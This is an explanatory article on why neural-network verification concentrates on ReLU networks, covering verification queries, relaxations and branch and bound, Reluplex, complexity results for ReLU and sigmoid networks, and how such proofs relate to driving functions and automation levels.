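# Why neural-network verification concentrates on ReLU networks, and whether it has been applied to automated driving

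## What it means to verify a neural network, and what counts as a driving function

Neural-network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a chosen set. It grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits, and became more urgent once engineers began to put learned networks into aircraft, medical software and cars. Most published work concerns networks built from one simple activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). This may be because ReLU makes proofs easier, or because researchers have kept to it out of habit. A separate question is whether anyone has applied these methods to the networks that drive cars.

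### Layers, activations and ReLU

A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a camera image, into another, such as a steering angle. It works in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In the notation of Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, the output of neuron i is

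yᵢ = f(Σⱼ ωᵢⱼxⱼ + θᵢ),

where the xⱼ are the inputs, the ωᵢⱼ the weights, θᵢ the bias and f the activation function. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification starts afterwards, when those numbers no longer change.

Without the activation function f, a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum plus a constant, and proving things about it would be easy. The activation function lets the network represent complicated relationships, but it also makes the proofs hard. ReLU is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is a weighted sum plus a constant inside each of them. Older activation functions, such as the sigmoid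 and the hyperbolic tangent, are smooth curves with no straight pieces.

### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network f, an input property P and an output property Q, in the notation of *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Q usually describes the behaviour that the engineer wants to rule out. A program called a verifier decides whether any input that satisfies P leads to an output that satisfies Q. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the network has the desired property for every input that satisfies P.

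A toy steering network for a gentle right-hand bend takes one input x, the car's distance in metres from the lane centre (positive to the left), and outputs y, the steering angle in degrees to the right. Two ReLU neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x), and the output is y = 3h₁ − 2h₂. The engineer wants to guarantee that the network never steers more than 5 degrees to the right while the car is within a metre of the centre. The input set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the output to rule out is y > 5. For x below zero, h₂ is zero and y = 3x + 3, which stays below 3. For x at or above zero, y = x + 3, which is at most 4. The query is therefore UNSAT, and the 5-degree limit holds. If the limit were 3.5 degrees, x = 1 would be a counterexample.

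Networks that process images take thousands of input values, and nobody can formally define the set of all pictures of a road. Researchers therefore mostly check how a network behaves on inputs close to one picture. The property they study most is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same label to every input within a distance ε of a given example. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) expresses this using the scores the network assigns to the labels. The score of the original label, minus the score of any other label, must be above zero for every input within that distance.

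Such a proof covers only the specified neighbourhood. In their survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues note that some researchers do not count robustness checks as verification, because the checks leave a large part of the input space unexplored. The definition above includes them as proofs about small sets of inputs, but the objection still matters when judging how much a given proof is worth.

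Some properties cannot be written in this format. For example, a car should always stop at a stop sign, but no list of inequalities over pixels picks out the images that contain one. Wörmann and colleagues describe a proposed workaround that uses a second network, the perception network, to represent the concept. The property then becomes that the control network decelerates whenever the perception network detects a stop sign. Existing verifiers can check this property, but the check does not show that the perception network detects every real sign.

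### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

The toy network shows how a verifier can be sound but incomplete. A quick method passes intervals through the network and ignores how the neurons depend on each other. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies somewhere between −2 and 6. These bounds are correct but loose, since h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 never occur together. The method could prove a limit of 7 degrees but not the limit of 5, although that limit also holds. Treating negative and positive x separately gave the exact answer, but it required looking at more than one case, and the number of cases can grow very quickly with the number of neurons.

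The choice of activation function affects how a verifier can solve the problem. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a verifier can solve it exactly if the network and both properties are piecewise linear, though in practice researchers often settle for bounds because they are faster to compute.

Soundness also depends on how the network is defined. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) begins with a "theoretical" network, a function whose parameters are exact real numbers. A car's computer uses rounded numbers, and the order in which it adds them can change the last digits of the result. A proof about the ideal function applies to the installed program only if the verifier accounts for these differences.

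### Testing and statistical guarantees

A test runs the network on one input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) says testing falls short in safety-critical uses because it leaves every other admissible input unexamined. Five tests of the toy network, at offsets of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 metre, would all give outputs below 5 degrees, but they would not show what the network does at 0.73 metres. Engineers can make testing much more effective by searching for failures instead of sampling blindly, a practice known as falsification. Finding a failure proves that the network violates the requirement, but a search that finds none does not prove that the network meets it, however long the search runs.

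Statistical guarantees lie between the two. If an engineer draws 10,000 inputs at random from some distribution of road scenes and the network handles all of them correctly, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such samples. This method works for networks of any size and with any activation function, but it allows for failures and holds only for scenes drawn from the same distribution. Wörmann and colleagues also cover methods that compute a bound on the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state. Some of these bounds are mathematical proofs that failure is rare under an assumed probability model.

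### Open loop and closed loop

When a neural network drives a car, its output changes where the car goes, which changes the network's next input. Open-loop verification leaves out this feedback and establishes what *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) calls a "static input-output relationship". Closed-loop verification treats the network as the controller of a moving system and checks a property of the system's motion. One team's entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) gives the example of a network that must keep a car at a safe distance over a period of time.

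The usual closed-loop method is reachability analysis, which computes every state the system could enter from a given set of starting states. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes a version that divides the possible states into cells. For each cell, an ordinary network verifier bounds the commands the network could give there, and a model of the vehicle's motion then shows which cells could come next. Repeating this step from the starting cells finds every cell the system could reach, and the system is safe if none of them is unsafe. A camera makes this much harder because the analysis also needs a model of the image the camera would produce from each position. No formula for that exists, so researchers replace the camera with a simplified model.

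Neither kind of result implies the other. The toy network respects its 5-degree limit at every offset, but the car might still leave the lane if the bend is tighter than expected. Conversely, a network could exceed a steering limit for a twentieth of a second with no visible effect on the car. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) tries to connect the two for a simulated car on a highway and an urban road, so that a proof about single camera frames agrees with what the car then does in simulation. The study uses sustained steering error instead of the momentary peak, and it assumes that an error persists for a fixed time before the car either recovers or leaves its lane. That time was calibrated on the highway, so the connection between the proof and the car's behavior depends partly on this calibration.

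### Driving functions

A driving function is a part of the driving task that software performs. Wörmann and colleagues divide the task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Situation interpretation includes predicting, for instance, whether the car in the next lane is about to cut in. Xiang and colleagues contrast such a chain of components with what they call behaviour reflex approaches, in which one network learns from recorded drives to map camera images directly to a human driver's steering angles. These are now commonly called end-to-end networks.

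| Driving function | Input | Output | A property one might try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera, lidar or radar data | Road users, lanes and signs, with their positions | A slight change of brightness never makes a detected pedestrian disappear |
| Prediction | Tracked road users and the road layout | Their likely next movements | A predicted path never requires an impossible acceleration |
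| Planning | The perceived and predicted scene | A manoeuvre or a path | The planner never picks a lane change into an occupied gap |
| Control | The chosen path and the vehicle's state | Steering, throttle and brake commands | The brake command exceeds a set value whenever the gap is too short |
| End-to-end | Sensor data | A driving command or a path | Fog up to a given density shifts the steering angle by less than 2 degrees |

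The properties differ greatly in difficulty. A controller may have only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, so an engineer can state the input set in metres and metres per second. A perception network has one input for every pixel, and its property usually has to refer to a particular image.

### What "highly automated" means

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). It defines six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5). At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver who must keep watching the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the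 roadside, but operates only under defined conditions. Level 5 has no such restriction.

"Highly automated" does not correspond to a single level on this scale. J3016 gives the name "High Driving Automation" to Level 4. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that German road traffic law has used "hoch- oder vollautomatisiert" (highly or fully automated) for functions that correspond only to Level 3. A government bill of January 2026 proposed to drop the phrase. In the broad sense, highly automated driving means that the system performs the whole driving task under defined conditions without constant human supervision, which includes both Level 3 and Level 4.

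SAE International assigns levels of driving automation according to the feature in use and the role its designers gave the human, so a lane-following network has no level of its own. It could be part of a Level 2 feature, with a driver watching, or one component of a Level 4 system. In both cases, a proof about the network is a proof about a driving function, but it is little evidence that a highly automated vehicle is safe. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment.

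### Proofs about other parts of the car

Many proofs in work on safe automated driving are not about a learned network. Some concern hand-written code, in which engineers have stated the behaviour line by line and reviewers can read it. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a study with Swedish vehicle makers, points out that a network may instead hold hundreds of millions of weights, and that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both required by the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, do not apply to it. The program that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs can exercise every line and reveal almost nothing about how the weights affect its output.

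Other methods check each planned path while the car is driving and reject any that could lead to a collision. This can make the car safer whatever produced the path, but each check covers only one path, and the network that plans them may keep producing unsafe ones.

### Where the two questions arise

Surveyors of neural-network verification have noted its concentration on ReLU more than once. Xiang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "the majority of recent results" dealt with piecewise linear activation functions, ReLU in particular, because researchers wanted to get around the difficulties that nonlinear functions cause. Tino Werner, who wrote the verification section of the survey by Wörmann and colleagues, notes that many works on non-recurrent networks, those without an internal memory, "focus mainly on ReLU activations". Werner gives no reason, but the history around the remark may suggest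 one. It follows an account of NEVER, one of the first verifiers, which could in principle handle general activation functions but coped with at most 20 hidden neurons. The survey then turns to Reluplex, a verifier designed around ReLU, which its developers introduced with that limit in view. The survey also lists tools for other activation functions.

The same survey covers driving more briefly than its title suggests. Its passage on applications is three sentences long. It calls the verification techniques "all relevant for autonomous driving" and matches those for convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) to perception and those for recurrent networks to planning. It neither names a driving network that had been verified nor says that there was none. Xiang and colleagues had earlier written of an urgent need to reason formally about driving systems, but the most concrete example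 in their section on driving is Sim-ATAV, a falsification framework that generates test cases in a virtual environment and searches them for failures, without proving that none exist. The lack of examples in two broad surveys is weak evidence that no such proofs existed, and only the individual studies can show which driving networks researchers had verified.

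## The case that ReLU networks are the natural target

According to Xiang and colleagues, researchers concentrate on piecewise linear functions to avoid the difficulties that nonlinear ones cause. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so a computer can settle any verification query written in linear inequalities by solving a finite number of linear problems. No known method always reaches an exact answer for deep networks built from smooth curves such as the sigmoid.

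### Two linear cases per neuron

Let c be the weighted sum that enters a neuron (including the bias) and z the neuron's output. With ReLU, either c ≤ 0 and z = 0, or c > 0 and z = c. Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, joins the two cases with a logical "or" for each neuron, which gives a formula of linear real arithmetic. Such formulas can contain addition, multiplication by constants and comparison, but not the product of two variables. The verification of ReLU networks is therefore decidable, because there is an algorithm that takes any such formula and always halts with the correct answer about whether it is true. The result also covers questions that a simple input-output query cannot express directly, such as whether two networks always choose the same label.

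A more practical route is to pick one case for every neuron. Every z then becomes a linear function of the network's inputs, and the query becomes a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of cases, so a verifier that solved all 2ⁿ linear programs would always get the right answer. With 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs, so a usable verifier can solve only a tiny fraction of them.

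### A network with two neurons

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The bound holds because y is zero for negative x, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5.

Interval bounds do not prove it. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, which gives only y ≤ 1.

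A better bound comes from the triangle relaxation. Suppose the verifier already knows that c lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above it. The neuron is then unstable, and the verifier replaces ReLU with three inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ c,  z ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality bounds the output above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the three inequalities enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph of ReLU between l and u. A stable neuron needs no triangle because only one linear piece of ReLU applies to it.

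Let z₁ be the output of ReLU(x) and z₂ the output of ReLU(x − 0.5). For z₁ the bounds are l = −1 and u = 1, so z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Since y subtracts z₂, the largest y comes from the smallest z₂ that the triangle allows, which is the larger of 0 and x − 0.5. The upper bound on y is therefore the maximum of

(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5),

which is 0.75, at x = 0.5. This improves on the interval bound but still exceeds 0.6. The excess comes from z₁, which the triangle allows to reach 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the real neuron outputs 0.5.

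The verifier now splits the neuron ReLU(x) into its two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, then z₁ = 0. The other neuron receives at most −0.5, so z₂ = 0 as well, and y = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then z₁ = x. The triangle for z₂ still requires z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so y is at most x − max(0, x − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5.

The larger of the two bounds is 0.5, the exact maximum, and the property holds. One split was enough, although the network has two unstable neurons. Splitting with only interval bounds would not have been enough, because in the case x ≥ 0 they would still have allowed z₁ to be 1 while z₂ was 0, and the bound would have stayed at 1.

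Finding the best value inside the triangles normally takes a linear-programming solver. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 survey from a formal verification perspective, describes a variant that needs less computation. It keeps one straight line above ReLU and one below it, so a program can pass the bounds through the layers without a solver. The result depends on the choice of lower line. In the example, z₂ ≥ 0 alone gives y ≤ 1, and z₂ ≥ x − 0.5 alone gives y ≤ 1.5. The line halfway between them, z₂ ≥ (x − 0.5)/2, brings the bound back to 0.75.

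### Why splitting makes the method complete

Branch and bound repeats these steps. The verifier computes a bound with the relaxation and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits an unstable neuron and bounds each case separately. It discards a case once its bound proves the property, and splits again where the bound is still too loose. It reports a counterexample as soon as it finds an actual input that violates the property.

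The procedure must end because each split removes one triangle, so with n unstable neurons, no branch can contain more than n splits. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, no relaxation remains and the case is an ordinary linear program. If the program has a solution, it yields a counterexample. If it has none, the case contains no counterexample. This is why a piecewise linear network allows a complete verifier.

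The number of cases can still double with every split, so n unstable neurons can mean 2ⁿ cases. But n can be much smaller than the number of neurons in the network, because a narrow input set leaves most weighted sums clearly positive or clearly negative. A split can also settle other neurons, as the case x ≤ 0 did for ReLU(x − 0.5). If the initial bounds leave 20 unstable neurons in a network of 10,000, the worst case is about a million linear programs, which is feasible. With 200 unstable neurons, the verifier needs good bounds to discard cases early.

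### Encoding the cases for a solver

Early verifiers passed the cases to existing solvers built for other purposes. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes the main types. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver replaces each inequality in a formula with a true-or-false placeholder and searches for a combination of truth values that makes the formula true. A separate procedure then checks whether the inequalities can have those truth values at the same time. If they can't, the solver adds the reason for the conflict to the formula and searches again. A mixed-integer solver works with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

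Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, spell out the mixed-integer version. Each neuron gets an extra variable s ≥ 0 and a switch d that is either 0 or 1. With M⁺ and M⁻ as constants large enough that c always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺, the constraints are

c = z − s,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ M⁺(1 − d),  s ≤ M⁻d.

If d = 0, s must be zero and z = c, so the neuron is active. If d = 1, z must be zero and c = −s, so the neuron is inactive. Engineers call this a big-M encoding. It needs a finite range for every weighted sum, which the verifier can always compute if the query limits every input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied mixed-integer programming to robustness in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

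A mixed-integer solver usually begins with the big-M encoding by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. If M⁺ = u and M⁻ = −l, eliminating d and s from these relaxed constraints leaves exactly the three inequalities of the triangle. Looser constants give a larger triangle. In the two-neuron network, setting both constants to 10 would weaken the bound on z₁ to (x + 10)/2 and the bound on y to 5.25, which is worse than the bound from plain intervals. Tight bounds on each neuron therefore help even before the solver starts splitting into cases.

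### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver built specifically for ReLU. An SMT solver can express each ReLU as an "or", but it may then have to work through all 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz and colleagues found that this happens in practice as well as in theory. Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts with values that break some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex handles ReLUs the same way, by storing c and z as separate variables, letting them temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, and fixing the violation later.

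One of the paper's examples shows these steps on a network with two hidden neurons, which receive x and −x, and an output that is the sum of their ReLUs. The query is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0, which violates the lower limit on the output, so it raises the output to 0.5. The linear equations then require one of the hidden neurons to output 0.5, although its input is still 0. Reluplex raises that input to 0.5 and, to satisfy the equations again, sets x to 0.5. The other neuron now receives −0.5 and outputs 0. Every constraint now holds, so the output can lie in that range, and Reluplex has established this without splitting a neuron.

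The solver splits on a neuron only when repairs keep failing, and Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs per neuron in their experiments. The solver also tightens the bounds on the variables as it works, which often shows that a neuron must be active or inactive. After the solver had split on about 10 per cent of the neurons, these bounds often fixed the state of all the others.

The 45 test networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, two general SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. It was fast on queries that needed no case splits and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

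Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that mattered for the aircraft. One required the network's score for the "clear of conflict" advice to stay below a set value when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, using about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computation in total, and timed out on four. It also found an input for which one network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace, confirming a discrepancy seen in simulations. For each of the ten properties, the average depth of nested splits was at most 69, in networks with 300 neurons.

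These results support the mathematical explanation, though not in its simplest form. NEVER, which was limited to 20 hidden neurons, handled sigmoid networks by replacing the curves with straight pieces, passing the result to an SMT solver, and refining the pieces when a counterexample turned out to be false. Reluplex reached 300 neurons by exploiting ReLU's straight pieces. But the general solvers mostly failed with the same straight pieces, so the gain also came from an algorithm that delayed the splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applied the Reluplex scheme to convolutional networks.

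### What the NP-completeness results say

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

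Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c", where any of the three may be negated. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU computes a clause as

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Another neuron adds up the clauses. With m clauses, the sum can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for ReLU networks would solve 3-SAT quickly too.

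Sälzer and Lange found gaps in this proof and repaired them. The network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a part that rejects values such as 0.3. Katz and colleagues' version was meant to accept only values very close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts everything in between. Their replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

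The other gap was in the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but had not shown that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each neuron uses, then solve the resulting linear program. If that program has a solution, it has one with a reasonable number of digits. The piecewise linearity that makes splitting work therefore also places the problem in NP.

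The problem stays hard even for severely restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases can only be zero, one positive value or one negative value. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved it for deep networks that are only four neurons wide. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of neurons with a piecewise linear activation stays below a fixed limit, however many purely linear neurons there are. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the difficulty comes from the number of piecewise linear neurons, which matches the count of 2ⁿ cases.

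NP-completeness describes the worst case. The networks in these proofs encode logic puzzles, and a trained controller may be far easier to verify on a small input set. A counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists has to cover every case, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short in general. In complexity terms, proving a property is coNP-complete.

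It is less clear how much of this carries over to local robustness. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, left open whether local robustness is coNP-complete for ReLU networks when the distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

### Sigmoid, tanh and the limits of exact answers

The sigmoid σ(c) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) follows a similar curve from −1 to 1. A verifier can split the range of c into smaller intervals and enclose the curve between straight lines in each. Each split tightens the enclosures, but they never become exact because the function is still curved within every interval.

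This usually causes no difficulty, because enough cuts will prove any property that holds with some margin. Cuts can fail when there is no margin, as with the network y = σ(x) + σ(−x) and the property y ≤ 1. The two terms always add up to exactly 1, so the property holds. But any straight line above σ(x) lies strictly above it somewhere in the interval, and the same is true of σ(−x), so the bound on their sum exceeds 1 in every interval, however small. A verifier that uses only cuts and straight lines would run forever. In the two-neuron ReLU network, one split is enough to prove y ≤ 0.5, even though the output reaches exactly 0.5.

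A better algorithm might recognise such identities, but it is not known whether any algorithm can always settle the question. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this problem to a famous one in logic. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. The logic problem, open since the 1950s, is whether an algorithm can still do this when the statements may also contain the exponential function.

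An algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify all sigmoid and tanh networks. The equation z = σ(c) is equivalent to (eᶜ + 1)z = eᶜ, and tanh has a similar form, so every query about such a network is a statement of the kind Tarski asked about.

The opposite direction has to show that a verifier for networks could decide Tarski's statements, although the layers of a network can only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Isac and colleagues build the missing operations from activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

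σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(ReLU(x) + 1) = ln x,

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. Once logarithms are available, so is multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The last term on the left is itself an activation function, called NLReLU, which few networks use. Isac and colleagues needed it for their proof and named its removal as future work.

By their theorem, if Tarski's problem has a positive answer, verification is decidable for every network built from sigmoid, tanh, NLReLU and ReLU. If the answer is negative, verification is undecidable for networks that may combine all of these, but ordinary sigmoid or tanh networks could still be decidable. The theorem therefore does not show that sigmoid verification is undecidable, although people sometimes read it that way. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer is positive if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved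 statement about exponentials, is true. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues still described the matter as resting on contested hypotheses.

Some questions about ReLU networks are also undecidable. Bournez and colleagues showed how to construct, for any given computer program, a ReLU network four neurons wide that simulates the program when each output is fed back in as the next input. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, whether such a network ever reaches a given region is undecidable, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt. This is relevant to closed-loop verification, where the same network acts repeatedly. The problem is decidable for a fixed number of steps, and many closed-loop proofs cover only a fixed period of time, for this or other reasons.

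| Network and question | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one pass, exact answer | Decidable, NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| ReLU, repeated without limit | Undecidable | Bournez and colleagues |
| Sigmoid, one hidden layer, exact answer | Decidable | Isac and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Sigmoid or tanh, any depth, exact answer | Open; decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer | Isac and colleagues |
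| Sigmoid, tanh, NLReLU and ReLU together, exact answer | Open; equivalent to Tarski's problem | Isac and colleagues |
| Sigmoid, tanh or GELU, one pass, fixed tolerance | Decidable within the tolerance, NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |

The last row of the table matters most in practice. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. With a tolerance δ, the verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every input keeps it more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. Bournez and colleagues proved that this version is NP-complete for all the common smooth activations, even in networks only six neurons wide. With this tolerance, verifying smooth networks is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks.

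dReal, an SMT solver that Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke introduced in 2013, offers a guarantee of this type for formulas with exponentials, sines and similar functions on bounded ranges. It is "delta-complete", which means that when it reports that a formula has no solution, the report is exact, and otherwise it reports that a slightly loosened version of the formula has a solution. If an engineer used it to check whether σ(x) + σ(−x) can exceed 1, it could correctly report a solution to the loosened version, and the engineer would not learn that the limit of 1 holds. But for a steering limit of 5 degrees, an uncertainty of a millionth of a degree would hardly matter.

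Exact verification remains harder for several smooth activations. Bournez and colleagues cite proofs by Wurm that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The proofs cover, for example, the arctangent and ELU, a ReLU variant with an exponential curve on the negative side. Researchers suspect that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. ReLU therefore does have a theoretical advantage, but it concerns exact verification.

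### Time limits and rounding errors

A complete verifier finishes if it has enough time, but on large problems it rarely does. Reluplex ran out of time on networks of 300 neurons, and image networks may have many thousands. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) combined a linear approximation of the whole network with a search over the neurons' cases. Ehlers reported a substantial gain in scale but called the method "quite fragile and prone to timeouts" on difficult properties, including some for a network that reads handwritten digits. When a verifier runs out of time, the engineer has neither a proof nor a counterexample, just as when an incomplete method is inconclusive.

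This objection considerably weakens the case for ReLU when networks are large. The result then depends mainly on how tight the bounds are before any splitting, and smooth functions have straight-line bounds too. ReLU keeps a smaller advantage because its triangle relaxation follows from a one-line formula. For a sigmoid, the best line depends on where it touches the curve, and *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) is mostly about how to find that line.

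Completeness still has some value under a time limit. When branch and bound stops, the bounds it has computed remain valid, so an engineer who could not prove a limit of 5 degrees may still have a proof of 5.3. Completeness makes a practical difference on small networks, where the verifier often finishes. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and many vehicle controllers have about as many, so an engineer can expect a definite answer for most of their properties.

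Rounding is a separate weakness. The proofs of soundness and completeness assume exact arithmetic, but Reluplex, the first complete verifier for ReLU networks of this size, used ordinary floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one type and rebuilt the equations from the originals if it exceeded one millionth. They said this raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

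The car's computer rounds too, and modelling that rounding makes verification harder. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantized networks, which store their numbers in a few bits, is PSPACE-hard when the property refers to those bits. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. The exact two-case description of a ReLU network therefore applies to an idealised network, and the complexity result for that network does not carry over to its quantized version.

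Rounding affects smooth networks at least as much as ReLU networks. Computing max(0, c) adds no error, since the result is either c or zero, so all the rounding in a ReLU network comes from the weighted sums. A sigmoid also requires approximating the exponential function, and that approximation can differ between software libraries. ReLU networks are also easier to check exactly. If the weights and the input are fractions, so is every value in the network, and a second program can repeat the calculation without error. Katz and colleagues suggested such a replay as a way to restore soundness. It cannot work in the same way for a sigmoid, because a sigmoid's value at any fraction other than zero is irrational.

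### Piecewise linear functions other than ReLU

Very little of this argument is specific to ReLU. Sälzer and Lange proved membership in NP for every piecewise linear activation, and Katz and colleagues expected their method to extend to max pooling, a layer that passes on the largest of several values. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, has two linear cases and would suit branch and bound equally well. An activation with k linear pieces gives up to kⁿ combinations for n neurons. This maximum is smallest when k is two, the fewest pieces a nonlinear function can have. The argument therefore gives researchers a reason to prefer ReLU to the sigmoid, but not to leaky ReLU.

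The developers of the first ReLU verifiers also justified their choice by what engineers were using in practice. Katz and colleagues described ReLUs as very widely used, and Ehlers defended the restriction to piecewise linear networks because modern architectures often used nothing else. A complete verifier for ReLU networks would have been much less useful, though just as attractive mathematically, if engineers had mostly built sigmoid networks in 2017.

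## The case that the ReLU focus is habit, and how other activations are handled

The developers of the first ReLU verifiers chose ReLU partly because engineers were already using it. The rival explanation for the focus is that verification researchers adopted ReLU because it was the standard activation when their field began to grow quickly, and have stayed with it because their test networks, tools and competitions are all set up for it.

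### How ReLU became the default

The order of events fits this explanation. NEVER appeared in 2010, when sigmoid networks were still common, and was not limited to ReLU. ReLU became the usual choice for image networks after AlexNet, a convolutional network that used it, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. By the time Reluplex appeared in 2017, a tool for ReLU networks covered much of what engineers were building.

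In the years that followed, researchers had tools for other activations. Wörmann and colleagues list DeepGO, which covers softmax, tanh and sigmoid layers, and Verisig, which translates a sigmoid controller into a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete switches. They also list POPQORN, which bounds the products of activations inside recurrent networks. These tools use bounds and approximations, so they did not replace the complete ReLU verifiers, but they show that verification could be extended to other activations.

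The Reluplex study also gave the field its best-known test, the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network scores five possible turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The standard test set checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 queries. Some queries originally took days and others never finished. The field's annual competition now allows 116 seconds per query.

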